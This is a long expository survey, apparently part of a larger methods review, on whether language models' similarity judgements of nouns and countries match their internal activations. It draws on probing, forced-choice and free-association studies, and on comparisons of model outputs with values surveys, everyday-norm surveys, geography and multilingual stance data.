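*From Associations to Activations*, by Louis Schiekiera and colleagues, compares judgements with activations in eight fairly small open chat models, using 5,000 English nouns. The team chose the nouns for their frequency, not because they name countries or social groups.

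In the forced-choice task, the prompt gives the model a cue word and 16 candidates and asks for the two most closely related to the cue. For "dog", a sensible answer might be "cat" and "leash". Each of the other 4,999 nouns appears with the cue exactly once, which takes 313 trials per cue, or 1.565 million trials per model across all 5,000 cues.

In free association, the prompt contains only the cue and a request for five single words. The team repeated this 126 times per cue at a temperature of 0.7, which adds 630,000 trials per model. Each cue therefore collects 630 responses, about the same as the 626 in the other task. The total across the eight models is more than 17.5 million trials.

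The responses go into a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response word. Some words are common responses to almost everything, so the team weighted each response by how much more often it follows this cue than cues in general:

weight(i, j) = max(0, log[P(j|i) / P(j)])

P(j|i) is the share of cue i's responses that are word j, and P(j) is word j's share of all responses. If "thing" makes up 2% of the responses to "dog" and 2% of all responses, its weight is log 1, which is 0. If "leash" makes up 1% of the responses to "dog" but only 0.1% of all responses, its weight is log 10, or 2.3. The similarity of two cues is the cosine between their rows. "Dog" and "cat" count as similar if the model tends to pick the same words in response to both, even if it never picks one in response to the other.

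Forced choice produces far more different words per cue than free association. Each cue has about 610 usable picks, all different words. If the picks for two cues were drawn at random from the 5,000 nouns, the cues would still share about 74, so forced choice can distinguish a pair that shares 60 picks from one that shares 120. In free association, the models often repeated words and gave an average of only 22 different words per cue, although each model used about 18,600 different words overall. Two unrelated cues will usually share none of these words, which makes their similarity zero. Free association can therefore show which words are close, but it can hardly distinguish a fairly distant pair from a very distant one.

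### How well the judgements match the activations

For the other matrix, Schiekiera and colleagues recorded the activations at each noun's tokens in every layer after the input. The nouns appeared in four kinds of text: 50 sentences from the web, whose activations they averaged; the question "What is the meaning of the word ...?"; and the instructions for each of the two tasks, without the list of candidates.

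The raw activations of all words tend to point in much the same direction, so the cosine between any two is high whatever the words mean. Centring corrects this by subtracting the average activation. For example, two words at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. The team subtracted the average over all the nouns, separately for each model, layer and kind of text.

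They then correlated the activation similarities of 500,000 pairs of nouns with five other sets of similarities. Two came from the model's own answers in the two tasks. FastText assigns each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that surround it in web text, and BERT is an older language model from Google. The fifth set is a consensus, the average activation similarity across all layers of the seven other models. These are the mean correlations:

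| Compared with the activations | All four kinds of text | 50 web sentences | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of other models | .74 | .57 | .79 to .80 |
| Forced choice | .43 | .35 | .43 to .46 |
| FastText | .20 | .15 | about .21 |
| Free association | .18 | .14 | .18 to .20 |
| BERT | .11 | .08 | about .12 |

Forced choice matches the activations much better than free association does, and about twice as well as FastText. But its correlation with the activations is only .43, so the two sets of similarities share about 18% of their variation, and a map made from the choices would be a rough guide to the activations.

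The advantage of forced choice nearly disappears for the closest neighbours. Of the five nouns nearest to a given noun in the activations, 20% are also among the five nearest according to forced choice, and 18% according to free association. Chance would give 0.1%. When the comparison extends to the 200 nearest nouns, the overlap for forced choice rises to 29%, whereas the overlap for free association is highest when only the five nearest are compared. This pattern would be expected if free association produces too few shared responses to place distant pairs. Free association may be good enough for finding the nouns most similar to a given country, but not for mapping how all the nouns relate.

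Forced choice also matched the activations less well for the least frequent third of the nouns (.37) than for the most frequent third (.47). If the same is true of countries, judgements about rarely mentioned countries will match the model's activations less closely than judgements about frequently mentioned ones.

### How much of the structure belongs to one model

The other models' activations predict a model's activations much better (.74) than its own choices do (.43). But this comparison favours the other models' activations, because they are the same kind of measure, come from the same kind of text, and are averaged over about 250 layers, which removes most of the noise. In the forced-choice task, each candidate appears with each cue only once, so a model's pick depends partly on which other 15 words were in the list.

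A regression shows more clearly how much the judgements add. Schiekiera and colleagues fitted it on pairs drawn from 4,000 of the nouns and tested it on all 499,500 pairs among the remaining 1,000, so none of the test words were used in fitting. With FastText, BERT and the consensus as predictors, it explained 56.9% of the variation in activation similarity (R² = .569). Adding both behavioural measures raised this to 58.7%, a gain of 1.8 percentage points, or about 4% of the variation the other predictors had left unexplained.

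The paper reports separate gains of 2.2 points for forced choice and 0.2 for free association, which do not quite fit this total. The appendix repeats both figures. If forced choice alone adds 2.2 points, the two together should add at least about that much, unless including free association makes the predictions worse. In the appendix's results without centring, the total gain of 1.0 point is instead larger than the separate gains combined, which are 0.4 and roughly zero. The averages may cover different sets of conditions. Whichever figures are right, the average gain is small, although the gain was 15.9 points for Gemma-2-9B with the web sentences.

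The result of another test does not necessarily contradict this. A classifier that was given a noun's similarity to 1,000 others identified which of the eight models had made the judgements 99.96% of the time with forced choice and 58.7% of the time with free association. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The forced choices therefore differ a great deal between models, but these differences may come from habits in answering, such as a preference for certain words or positions in the list, which need not match anything in how the models' activations arrange the nouns.

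The results show that a model's judgements reveal internal structure, but mostly structure that it shares with other models. Forced choice is therefore better for learning how language models in general arrange nouns than for finding what is specific to one model.

### Ratings of numbers

Direct similarity ratings are closer to Wish's method for nations. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) had six models rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the two ratings.

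The similarity ratings reflected both the numerical distance between two numbers and their edit distance. Numerical distance was measured on a scale where 1 and 10 are as far apart as 10 and 100. Edit distance is the number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other, so 100 and 200 are one edit apart. Together, the two distances explained about 73% of the variation in the ratings. Numerical distance alone explained 61%, and edit distance alone explained 21%.

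The prompt's wording changed how much of the variation edit distance alone explained. It explained 16% when the team wrote the numbers as int(100) and int(200), which marks them as integers in programming, and 31% when the team used str(), which marks them as text.

The team then looked for both kinds of similarity inside Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the activations at the last token of the rating prompt, just before the model gives its answer, and trained two linear probes on them, one to predict numerical distance and the other to predict edit distance. A linear probe makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the activations. On 250,000 pairs, the predictions correlated at .92 with numerical distance and at .65 with edit distance, so both kinds of information were present when the model was about to rate a pair. This does not prove that the model used either one to rate the pair, because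 the team trained the probes to find these distances.

Some countries have similar names. Iran and Iraq differ by one letter, Austria and Australia by two, and South Korea, South Sudan and South Africa share a word. A study of countries should check whether edit distance between the names helps to predict the ratings, since a high rating caused by similar names could otherwise be mistaken for evidence that the model represents the countries as similar.

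### Seventy-five countries in three models

Arif and colleagues provide the best evidence on how activations arrange countries. They used 9,261 everyday situations, which another model had written from descriptions of customs in the Cultural Atlas, a website that profiles many countries. The situations do not name a country, but a separate sentence can, such as "This interaction takes place in Indonesia." The team recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 26 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B and layer 36 of 64 in Qwen-3.5-27B. They had chosen these layers beforehand using other situations. Before computing the distances between countries, they subtracted the mean over all 75 countries from each country's average activation.

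The three models arranged the countries in similar ways. Over the 2,775 pairs, the distances in Llama and Qwen correlated at .86, and those in Gemma correlated at .70 with each of the others. The table gives the main results for each model:

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance within a world region, as a share of the distance between regions | .78 | .81 | .72 |
| Correlation with distances in the World Values Survey | .34 | .28 | .52 |
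| The same after removing geography | .25 | .23 | .44 |
| Correlation between how far naming a country moves the activations and how much it improves the answers | .56 | .49 | .65 |
| The same without five English-speaking countries | .46 | .40 | .59 |

Countries in the same region were 19% to 28% closer than countries in different regions, but region leaves much of the arrangement unexplained. The team also compared the activations with the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes to subjects such as family, religion and trust and includes 43 of the 75 countries. They built a profile of each country from 35 survey measures, then compared the distances between profiles with the distances between activations for all 903 pairs. The agreement was moderate for Qwen and weak for the other two models. Whether two countries are in different regions correlates with the survey distances at .28,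 so Gemma's activations matched the survey no better than region alone. But all three models' correlations remained after the team removed the effects of geographic distance and region, and none of 2,000 random reshuffles of the country labels produced correlations as strong.

These distances are hard to interpret because each country's average reflects its situations as well as its name. Indonesia's situations come from Indonesia's profile and Thailand's from Thailand's. If neighbouring countries have similar customs, their situations will also be similar, and their averages would be close even if the name had no effect. The three models were also given the same situations, which would raise the agreement between them. Arif and colleagues suggest that the shared arrangement reflects how the models' training text describes countries. That is plausible, but the shared situations could explain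 part of it. Computing the same distances from the prompts without a country would show how much.

### How far naming a country moves the activations

Another of the team's measures largely avoids this problem, because it compares each situation with itself. The shift is the change in the activations when the prompt names the country, relative to their size without it:

shift = ‖h_country − h_none‖ / ‖h_none‖

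Here h_country and h_none are the lists of activations with and without the country's name, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector. A shift of 0.4 means that adding the country's name moves the activations by 40% of their original length.

Of the 75 countries, the United States had the smallest shift in all three models, between 52% and 73% of the average for countries outside the English-speaking group. This suggests that a model given no country already behaves roughly as if it were in the United States. Consistent with this, when no country was named, the models' advice matched the documented custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States than for the other 70. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

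Naming the country improved the advice more for countries with larger shifts, with correlations of .49 to .65. This does not show that the shift causes the improvement, because advice that is already right without the country has little room to improve, and customs that differ from American ones could produce both a large shift and a large improvement. The relationship held without the five English-speaking countries, so they do not fully explain it.

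The shift might also be an internal measure of a country's salience. The United States has the smallest shift, and models named it more often than any other country in Kamruzzaman and Kim's adjective task. A researcher could test whether the two measures agree for other countries, and whether either predicts the asymmetries in similarity ratings.

### Activations that the answers do not follow

Arif and colleagues also tested prompts that name a country and state a false custom for it, for example that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately. Llama and Gemma gave the correct advice in only 18% and 16% of these cases, and Qwen in 43%. Yet the arrangement of countries in Llama's activations hardly changed. Its distances correlated at .96 with those from prompts that stated no custom, compared with .66 for Gemma and .86 for Qwen, although using the same situations in both sets of prompts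 would by itself keep these correlations high. Interventions that stopped the model from using the false statement restored most of the correct answers, so the model still encoded the correct customs.

A judged map could therefore differ from the activations because something in the prompt overrides what the model has stored. This is more likely if the rating prompt includes a claim about one of the countries.

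A linear probe on the activations could still predict, before the first word of the answer, whether the model would reject the false custom. Given two cases from the same country, one where the model rejected the custom and one where it didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 79% of the time for Llama, 84% for Gemma and 92% for Qwen. A probe given only the words of the prompt was right 65% to 68% of the time. The models also rejected false customs more often for countries whose shifts pointed in unusual directions. The correlations were .43, .46 and .68, and controlling for each model's knowledge of the country lowered them only slightly. In Llama and Gemma, however, the relationship was strong only in the middle layers.

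After further training on examples with false customs, the models gave the correct advice in 85% to 93% of cases, even for eight countries left out of the training. They had probably learned to give less weight to stated customs in general. The trained Llama also followed a genuine request from someone in the situation, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on, only 26% of the time, down from 75%.

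The same benchmark offers another comparison of forced choice with open answers. When the prompt named the country and offered two options, the models chose the right one in 76% to 87% of cases, but they gave the right advice unprompted in only 58% to 75%. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate what models do in practice. Much of the gap may come from guessing, since a guess between two options is right half the time. The usual correction for guessing doubles the score and subtracts 100. Llama then scores 51% on forced choice and 58% on open advice, Gemma 67% and 63%, and Qwen 75% on both. On this evidence, forced choice does not clearly reveal more knowledge than open questions. Its advantage with the nouns more likely comes from the fuller table of responses.

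### The choice of layer, token and prompt

The results for countries depend heavily on the layer. At the layers fixed in advance, Qwen's distances agreed much better with the World Values Survey (.52) than Llama's (.34) or Gemma's (.28). At each model's best layer, agreement was almost equal, with Qwen at .54, Gemma at .53 (layer 40) and Llama at .51 (layer 8). However, picking the best of many layers after seeing the results favours layers that scored well by chance.

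The link between shift and improvement varied even more in Gemma. It was negative at layers 16 to 22, .49 at layer 26 and about .70 from layer 28 to layer 44.

The best layer to use instead depends on the property. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tried to predict 58 properties of words, most of them based on people's ratings or reactions, from the activations of ten models. The last layer was not the best for any property in any model, presumably because it mainly serves to predict the next token. Properties such as word frequency were easiest to predict from earlier layers, and properties such as concreteness and emotional tone from later ones.

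A map of countries built from a model's early layers could group them by their names. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found that country-specific patterns in the early layers of Gemma-2-9B mainly reflected surface cues, such as a country's name or the word for its people. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) found that a probe on a smaller Gemma model could identify the nationality of an assigned persona best at layer 18, and that the model's text showed only part of this information.

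The choice of token matters because these models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token can reflect only that token and the text before it. In the prompt "How alike are Brazil and India?", the activations at "Brazil" are the same whatever the second country is. Anything the model computes about the pair can appear only from "India" onwards. Similarly, the activations at "South" are the same whether the next word is "Korea" or "Africa".

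For names of several tokens, *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that averaging over all the tokens usually preserved the name better than using only the last one. Using a token far from the name can lose much more information. In *NER Retriever* (2025), a system that searches for named things of a given type, the retrieval score was 0.19 with the last token of the name and 0.03 with the last token of the whole text. The last token of the prompt was still a reasonable choice for Arif and colleagues, who wanted to know what the model was about to do with the country, but the name's own tokens are better for finding out what the model associates with the name.

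The best kind of text for extracting activations also depends on the purpose. Tikhomirova and Wulff predicted word properties best from activations averaged over 50 ordinary sentences, less well from a question about the word's meaning, and much less well from the word alone. The extraction method changed their results about as much as the choice of model did. For Schiekiera and colleagues, the same averaging gave the worst match with forced choice, and it moved the best layer from about 30% of the way through the model to about 72%.

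These findings are compatible, because one study predicted mostly human data and the other predicted the model's own choices. Ordinary sentences bring in a word's many uses, which helps predict general properties such as how concrete it is. A short prompt about the word alone is closer to the model's input when it makes a choice. An exact match with the task seems unnecessary, since the free-association instructions predicted forced choice as well (.46) as the forced-choice instructions did.

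### What a study of countries would need

A joint study could start with the 5,550 ratings that cover all pairs of 75 countries in both orders, and collect activations from the same model. It should combine every country with the same situations to separate the effect of the country from that of the situation. With 200 situations, this takes 15,000 prompts, plus 200 without a country to measure how adding one shifts the activations.

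The study should also record the model's activations during the rating task. Situations about gifts and greetings bring out customs, whereas asking how similar two countries are may bring out politics or wealth. If the ratings matched the activations from the rating prompt but not those from the situations, the model would probably be weighing different features in the two settings.

Forced choice would need changes for a list this short. With 16 candidates per trial, comparing a country with the other 74 takes five trials and produces only ten picks. Reshuffling the candidates 60 times would give 600 picks per country, close to the number for each noun, and would require 22,500 trials per model. Each pair would then have a count from 0 to 60 instead of a single yes or no, and the results would not depend on one particular grouping of candidates.

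The researcher could choose the layer using 38 of the countries and test it on the 666 pairs among the other 37. The comparison should also include predictors based on the spelling of the names, word vectors such as FastText, geography and the consensus of other models. Cosine distance is also a convention. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that no measure of distance between activations is certain to correspond to anything psychological, so the researcher would be sensible to name a second measure in advance.

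To find out whether the ratings reveal anything about one particular model, the researcher could compare each model's ratings with the other models' activations as well as its own. Let r(A,B) be the correlation between model A's ratings and model B's activations. Then

own-model advantage = [r(A,A) + r(B,B) − r(A,B) − r(B,A)] / 2

Suppose that Llama's ratings correlate at .52 with Llama's activations and at .55 with Qwen's, while Qwen's ratings correlate at .51 with Llama's activations and at .60 with Qwen's. Both sets of ratings correlate more strongly with Qwen's activations, perhaps because these are less noisy, and this makes Llama's ratings seem to describe Qwen better than Llama. The formula largely cancels such differences and gives an advantage of .03. An advantage near zero would mean that the ratings reflect only what the models have in common.

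The study could include only open models, but if judged maps matched the activations in several of them, researchers would have better grounds for trusting a judged map of a closed model, whose activations they cannot inspect.

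## Comparing the arrangement of countries with surveys and geography

Similarity ratings have no correct answers, so a map of countries based on them can be accurate only relative to something the researcher chooses to compare it with. Researchers can compare the map with at least four things, namely where the countries are, how their people answer surveys, how rich or prestigious they are, and how similar the text around their names is. These overlap a great deal because neighbouring countries often have similar incomes and values, and newspapers mention them together. A map that matches one will therefore usually match the others to some extent.

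Pairs of countries that are close on one measure but far apart on another are the most useful for telling which measure the model's arrangement follows. Australia is very far from Britain but close to it in language, wealth and values. North and South Korea share a border and a language but have very different economies. Statistical controls can separate the measures across many pairs at once. After Arif and colleagues controlled for geography, the activations they recorded still agreed with the World Values Survey, so location alone does not explain that agreement.

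As of December 2026, nobody appears to have compared a large map made from a language model's similarity ratings with any of the four. The evidence comes instead from word vectors, activations, and models' answers to survey questions about one country at a time.

### Location and wealth in earlier models

Older word vectors, of the kind that FastText produces, already encoded countries' location and wealth. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) trained a simple model on the vectors of some of 260 countries and used it to predict the attributes of the rest. They measured error as the typical distance between a country's predicted and true rank, as a share of the whole list. The error was 7% for latitude and longitude and 11% for income per head, compared with 30% and 27% for a baseline that always guessed the average. The predictions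 were worse than the baseline for the number that an international standard assigns to each country, roughly in alphabetical order. Telephone calling codes had an error of only 12%, because they follow geography.

A property that a trained model can extract may still have little influence on which countries are close together. In *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?*, Libovický (2023) looked for the dimension along which 40 European countries differed most. He gave sentences such as "They come from Germany", in 13 languages, to four models that turn a whole sentence into one list of numbers. The main dimension separated Eastern from Western Europe in every language in three models, and in 85% of the languages in the fourth. Its average correlation with national income per head ranged from .47 to .79. Because Western Europe is richer than Eastern Europe, these figures cannot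 show whether the dimension reflects wealth or the Cold War division.

Libovický also tested whether the models arranged countries by prestige. He found the dimension that best separated sentences about prestigious and less prestigious jobs, then placed the countries on it. In three models, the countries' positions barely correlated with income (.08 or .09). Only a small model trained to imitate a larger one showed a clear link (.41). So most of the models arranged European countries by something related to wealth but different from job prestige.

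Geography had a weaker influence in the one early study that compared distances directly. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-Neo, a small open model, represents 100 countries. For each country, they ranked the others by distance in the activations and by distance on the globe. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between .20 and .21, depending on how they measured distance in the activations. So for any given country and two others picked at random, the geographically nearer one was also closer in the activations about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The prompts began "The latitude and longitude of", which should have favoured geography. Chen and colleagues call these findings "not highly robust or conclusive".

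Yet the same team could predict the coordinates of cities quite well with a probe trained on the activations. Both results can hold because a probe can use just the few directions that carry location, while a distance between activations depends on every direction. A map made from similarity ratings is more like the distance, so good predictions from a probe give little reason to expect that the map will match geography.

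### Maps from word statistics alone

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) mapped 50 large American cities from newspaper text by applying MDS to the similarities between the contexts in which the city names appeared. The resulting maps correlated with the real map at .53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, .43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and .28 for the *New York Times*. All three resembled the real map more than expected by chance, although they fitted the similarity data poorly. Their stress values were between .32 and .35, only slightly below the .37 that Borg found for fifty random points.

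This result underlies a standard objection to claims that language models contain a map of the world. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) decoded landmark positions from Llama-3-8B with an average error of 535 miles. The first commenter cited Louwerse and Zwaan and suspected that very simple models would give similar results.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the objection on the data that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used for the best-known claim of this kind. He trained the same type of probe on word vectors and on the activations of two language models, then used the probes to predict the coordinates of 5,984 places left out of training. "Entity vectors" in the table are fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, so they distinguish places that share a name.

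| Source of the prediction | Variation explained, latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km |
| fastText word vectors | 59% / 62% | 3,038 km |
| Entity vectors | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 77% / 81% | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 89% / 90% | 758 km |

Word statistics recover a good part of the layout, and Llama-2 does clearly better, but most of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country. On a slightly larger set of places, assigning each place the average position of its true country explained 96% to 97% of the variation. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated with true latitude at only .35.

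A further problem for a map of countries is that the probe learns during training where each country lies. It can then place a new French town correctly just by identifying it as French. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, every source in the table predicted that continent's places worse than a guess at their average position. This is a severe test, since the probe has to extrapolate to a part of the world absent from its training data. Still, the result means that the high scores don't establish that the activations themselves arrange the continents correctly. MDS avoids this problem because it doesn't use the true coordinates.

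Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics produce maps at all. Suppose that the probability of finding words i and j near each other in text is

P(i,j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

where P(i) and P(j) are how common the two words are and C depends only on how far apart the things they name are in time or space. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors trained on such text take on a regular shape that reflects those distances. The months form a circle and historical years a curved line, and the same shapes appear in large language models. The circle survived even when the team removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year. Countries may well behave the same way. If someone deleted every sentence that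 names both Norway and Sweden, text about each would still mention skiing, monarchy and Lutheran churches.

In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2021) experimentally controlled which words occurred together. They found a condition in which standard word-statistics models could no longer reproduce a map, which fits the same explanation.

The objection does not make a geographic map wrong, since text about countries reflects where they really are. It does mean that a match with geography is weak evidence of anything beyond associations between words. The appropriate control is to compute distances between the same countries from fixed word vectors and see how much of the match remains. If J stands for the judged dissimilarities, G for geographic distances and W for word-vector distances, the partial correlation is

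r(J,G | W) = [r(J,G) − r(J,W) × r(G,W)] / √{[1 − r(J,W)²] × [1 − r(G,W)²]}

Suppose, using invented numbers, that J and G correlate at .50 and each of the other two pairs correlates at .60. The result would then be (.50 − .36)/.64, or .22, so more than half of the apparent match with geography would disappear.

### Positions on a map of values

Surveys offer a comparison that depends less on location. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes derived from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. For each of 40 countries, they asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate what share of the population would choose each answer to ten of the survey's questions.

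The models placed countries fairly accurately. Their average error, measured as the distance from a country's latest surveyed position, ranged from 0.15 for Gemini to 0.24 for Qwen, on a map where the average country lies 0.40 from the centre. When the prompt didn't name a country, the average error was 0.49 to 0.62. Iran had the smallest error (0.09) and Thailand the largest (0.40). Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors.

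Part of this error would not affect a map of similarities. Qwen placed countries too far towards both self-expression and secular values, an average shift of about 0.14, but moving every country by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. The remaining error is still large enough to rearrange countries that lie close together.

The models did much worse at change over time. Daryani and colleagues gave them the year of each survey since about 1999 and compared how their answers moved with how the survey results moved. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model covered only 45% to 68% of the distance in the surveys. Four countries had hardly changed, and all the models moved them more than the surveys did. Six countries had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in four of the 24 combinations of country and model.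 When the prompt named no year, the survey that best matched a model's answers was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. A map made from similarity judgements could be out of date in the same way, so it makes sense to compare it with several rounds of a survey before calling it inaccurate.

### Everyday norms

The results for everyday behaviour are far less favourable. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which about 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in ten situations each. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating for every society and situation.

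They tested separately whether the models got the size of the differences between societies right and whether they got right which societies score high and low. The standard deviation of the models' estimates across societies was only 43% to 49% of the survey's. To test whether the right societies scored high and low, the team correlated the models' estimates with the survey across societies for each situation. These correlations averaged between .23 and .33, and correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised them only to between .26 and .40.

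Within a society, the models spread their ratings across situations more widely than people did, so they were not simply avoiding the ends of the scale. They predicted fairly well which societies object to kissing and flirting, but not which object to talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about norms that concern vulgarity. Prompts in local languages helped modestly, removing 22% to 69% of the shortfall in spread, depending on the model. But no model, prompted in either English or Arabic, recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which had used the same Arabic questionnaire.

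Daryani and colleagues, by contrast, found a significantly reduced spread in only three of eight combinations of model and axis: both of Claude's axes (65% and 88% of the surveyed spread) and one of Qwen's (77%). The two studies used different models, but the type of question probably matters more. Researchers and journalists have written about the Inglehart–Welzel map for decades, but hardly anyone writes about everyday norms such as whether Peruvians mind people reading newspapers at a party. Each axis of the map also averages several questions, so errors on single questions partly cancel. The norms survey is also a weaker benchmark, because its samples were not representative and averaged 70% students. However, when the researchers who used it asked GPT-5 about students specifically, the model's accuracy hardly improved.

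### The country label and the answer scale

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, examined which part of a prompt makes a model's answers differ between countries. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered 42 questions from the European Social Survey as if they were real respondents, 685 from each of 30 countries. When the prompt gave Qwen only a respondent's gender, age and year of birth, its country averages did not correlate with the real ones (the median correlation across questions was −.03). Adding the country's name raised the median to .52. The country's name alone did just as well, and fuller profiles with income, education and politics did not consistently improve the correlation.

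Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. The correlation was most negative, at −.82, for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11, a higher number means less of what the question asks about. The prompts for these gave only a range of numbers, without stating which end meant agreement. In a follow-up test, Wang labelled both ends of the scale in words. Adding the country's name then improved the ranking on eight of ten such questions, whereas with bare numbers it had usually made the ranking worse.

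A similarity scale needs the same protection. If a model treated 1 as "most similar" when the researcher meant the opposite, MDS would put the most similar countries furthest apart, and ordinal MDS would not correct the error. The prompt that Sanders and colleagues used for rocks avoids this by stating what 1, 5 and 9 mean.

Wang also shows that a summary figure can easily make a model look more accurate than it is. The correlation between the model's answers and the survey's was .82 across all countries and questions together, but the median for a single question was .44. Some questions had scales from 0 to 10 and others from 1 to 4, so both sets of answers were higher on the 0-to-10 questions, and this alone produces a high correlation.

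Wang predicted each country's survey answers without a language model, by averaging the answers of its regional neighbours. These predictions did better than Qwen's, with a median correlation of .55 and a typical error of about 6% of the scale, compared with 18% for Qwen. Using region and income per head together raised the correlation to .62. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen, because these predictions use real survey answers from other countries. But it shows that a model could agree moderately with a survey by using little more than each country's location and income. Wang concludes that the model attaches one general assumption to each country's name, and the design cannot show whether this comes from survey knowledge or from stereotypes.

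### How a high correlation can hide small differences

Correlation ignores the size of differences, so a model can rank countries perfectly and still make them look much too alike. Here are four invented countries, with scores on two survey questions:

| Country | Religion, survey | Religion, model | Trust, survey | Trust, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5.0 | 4 | 4 |
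| C | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 6.0 | 1 | 1 |

On religion, the model's scores correlate perfectly with the survey's but have only a quarter of the spread. The gap between A and D is 1.5, compared with 6 in the survey. If religion were the only question, a map made from the model's scores would still show the correct relative distances between countries.

When both questions are used together, the arrangement of the countries changes. In the survey, A's nearest neighbour is B, at a distance of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6, while C is 4 away. In the model's answers, B is √(0.5² + 3²), or 3.0, from A, and C is 1 away. A's nearest neighbour is now C, even though the model's answers correlate perfectly with the survey on each question. Claude's answers showed this kind of uneven compression, retaining 65% of the real spread on the traditional–secular axis and 88% on the other.

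Multiplying the correlation (r) by the ratio of the model's spread to the survey's (k) gives the number of points by which the model's answers differ, on average, when two countries differ by one point in the survey. For everyday norms this is roughly 0.10 to 0.16 points. In Wang's test with the country's name and few other details, r was .52 and k was .22, which gives about 0.11.

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

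A country's position can also come from answers that are not about that country. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, producing 67,200 ratings across the three models. He scored each language by subtracting average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, then gave each country the average score of its official languages.

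The balance favoured Ukraine in every language, from −70 in Ukrainian to −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Russian scored −45. Countries with relatively more Russia-leaning scores tended to have:

- more favourable opinions of Russia in a 2024 Pew survey (r = .57, 35 countries)
- less support for Ukraine in United Nations votes (r = .38, 183 countries)
- lower aid to Ukraine relative to the size of their economies (r = −.71 between the score and aid, 41 donors)

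All three models showed each of these relationships. The relationships also held when Chupilkin combined countries with identical official languages, so they do not come from counting Spanish or Arabic many times. But most countries' scores were close together, with a standard deviation of only 4.7 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

Chupilkin suggests that propaganda may have spread through text in many languages and from there into the models, but he did not trace this in training data. Models' poor understanding of some languages might also explain part of the global pattern. A model that understands a language poorly may agree with opposing statements to a similar degree, which moves the balance towards zero. Since every balance is negative, this would look like a shift towards Russia. Sango has very little written text, and the Maldives and Laos were also near the Russia-leaning end.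 Poor understanding could hardly explain the differences among well-documented European languages, however. Under either explanation, the study compares models' answers in different languages, not how a model asked in one language represents the countries.

### From survey answers to a map of similarity

A similarity question names two countries but, unlike a survey question, doesn't specify which feature to consider. Accurate survey answers therefore show that a model has information about values, but not how much weight it gives them when it compares countries. A model could correctly report that Poland is much more religious than the Czech Republic and still rate the two as very similar because they are neighbours with related languages. Errors in survey answers may not carry over to similarity ratings either. A model whose survey estimates all fall near the middle of the scale might use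 the full range from 1 to 9 when it compares pairs.

A researcher could test this by collecting both survey answers and similarity ratings from the same model. The distances between countries in the model's survey answers would show how it describes their values. If these distances predicted its similarity ratings better than the real survey did, the ratings would probably reflect the model's own picture of national values, including its errors.

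The four possible sources could then compete in one regression over all pairs of countries:

judged dissimilarity = b₀ + b₁(geographic distance) + b₂(difference in values) + b₃(difference in income) + b₄(word-vector distance)

The survey data would limit this regression to 903 pairs of Arif and colleagues' countries. As with RSA, the researcher should test the coefficients by shuffling whole countries rather than single pairs. The sources overlap, so the separate coefficients will be uncertain, and b₄ may partly measure the real geography and wealth that text reflects.

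Running the same regression on people's ratings would show whether the sources have similar weights in the model's judgements and in people's. Wish's data are too small and too old for this. New raters should come from several countries, since a Korean and a Brazilian may reasonably weigh politics and distance quite differently.

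## Whether the structure affects what the model does

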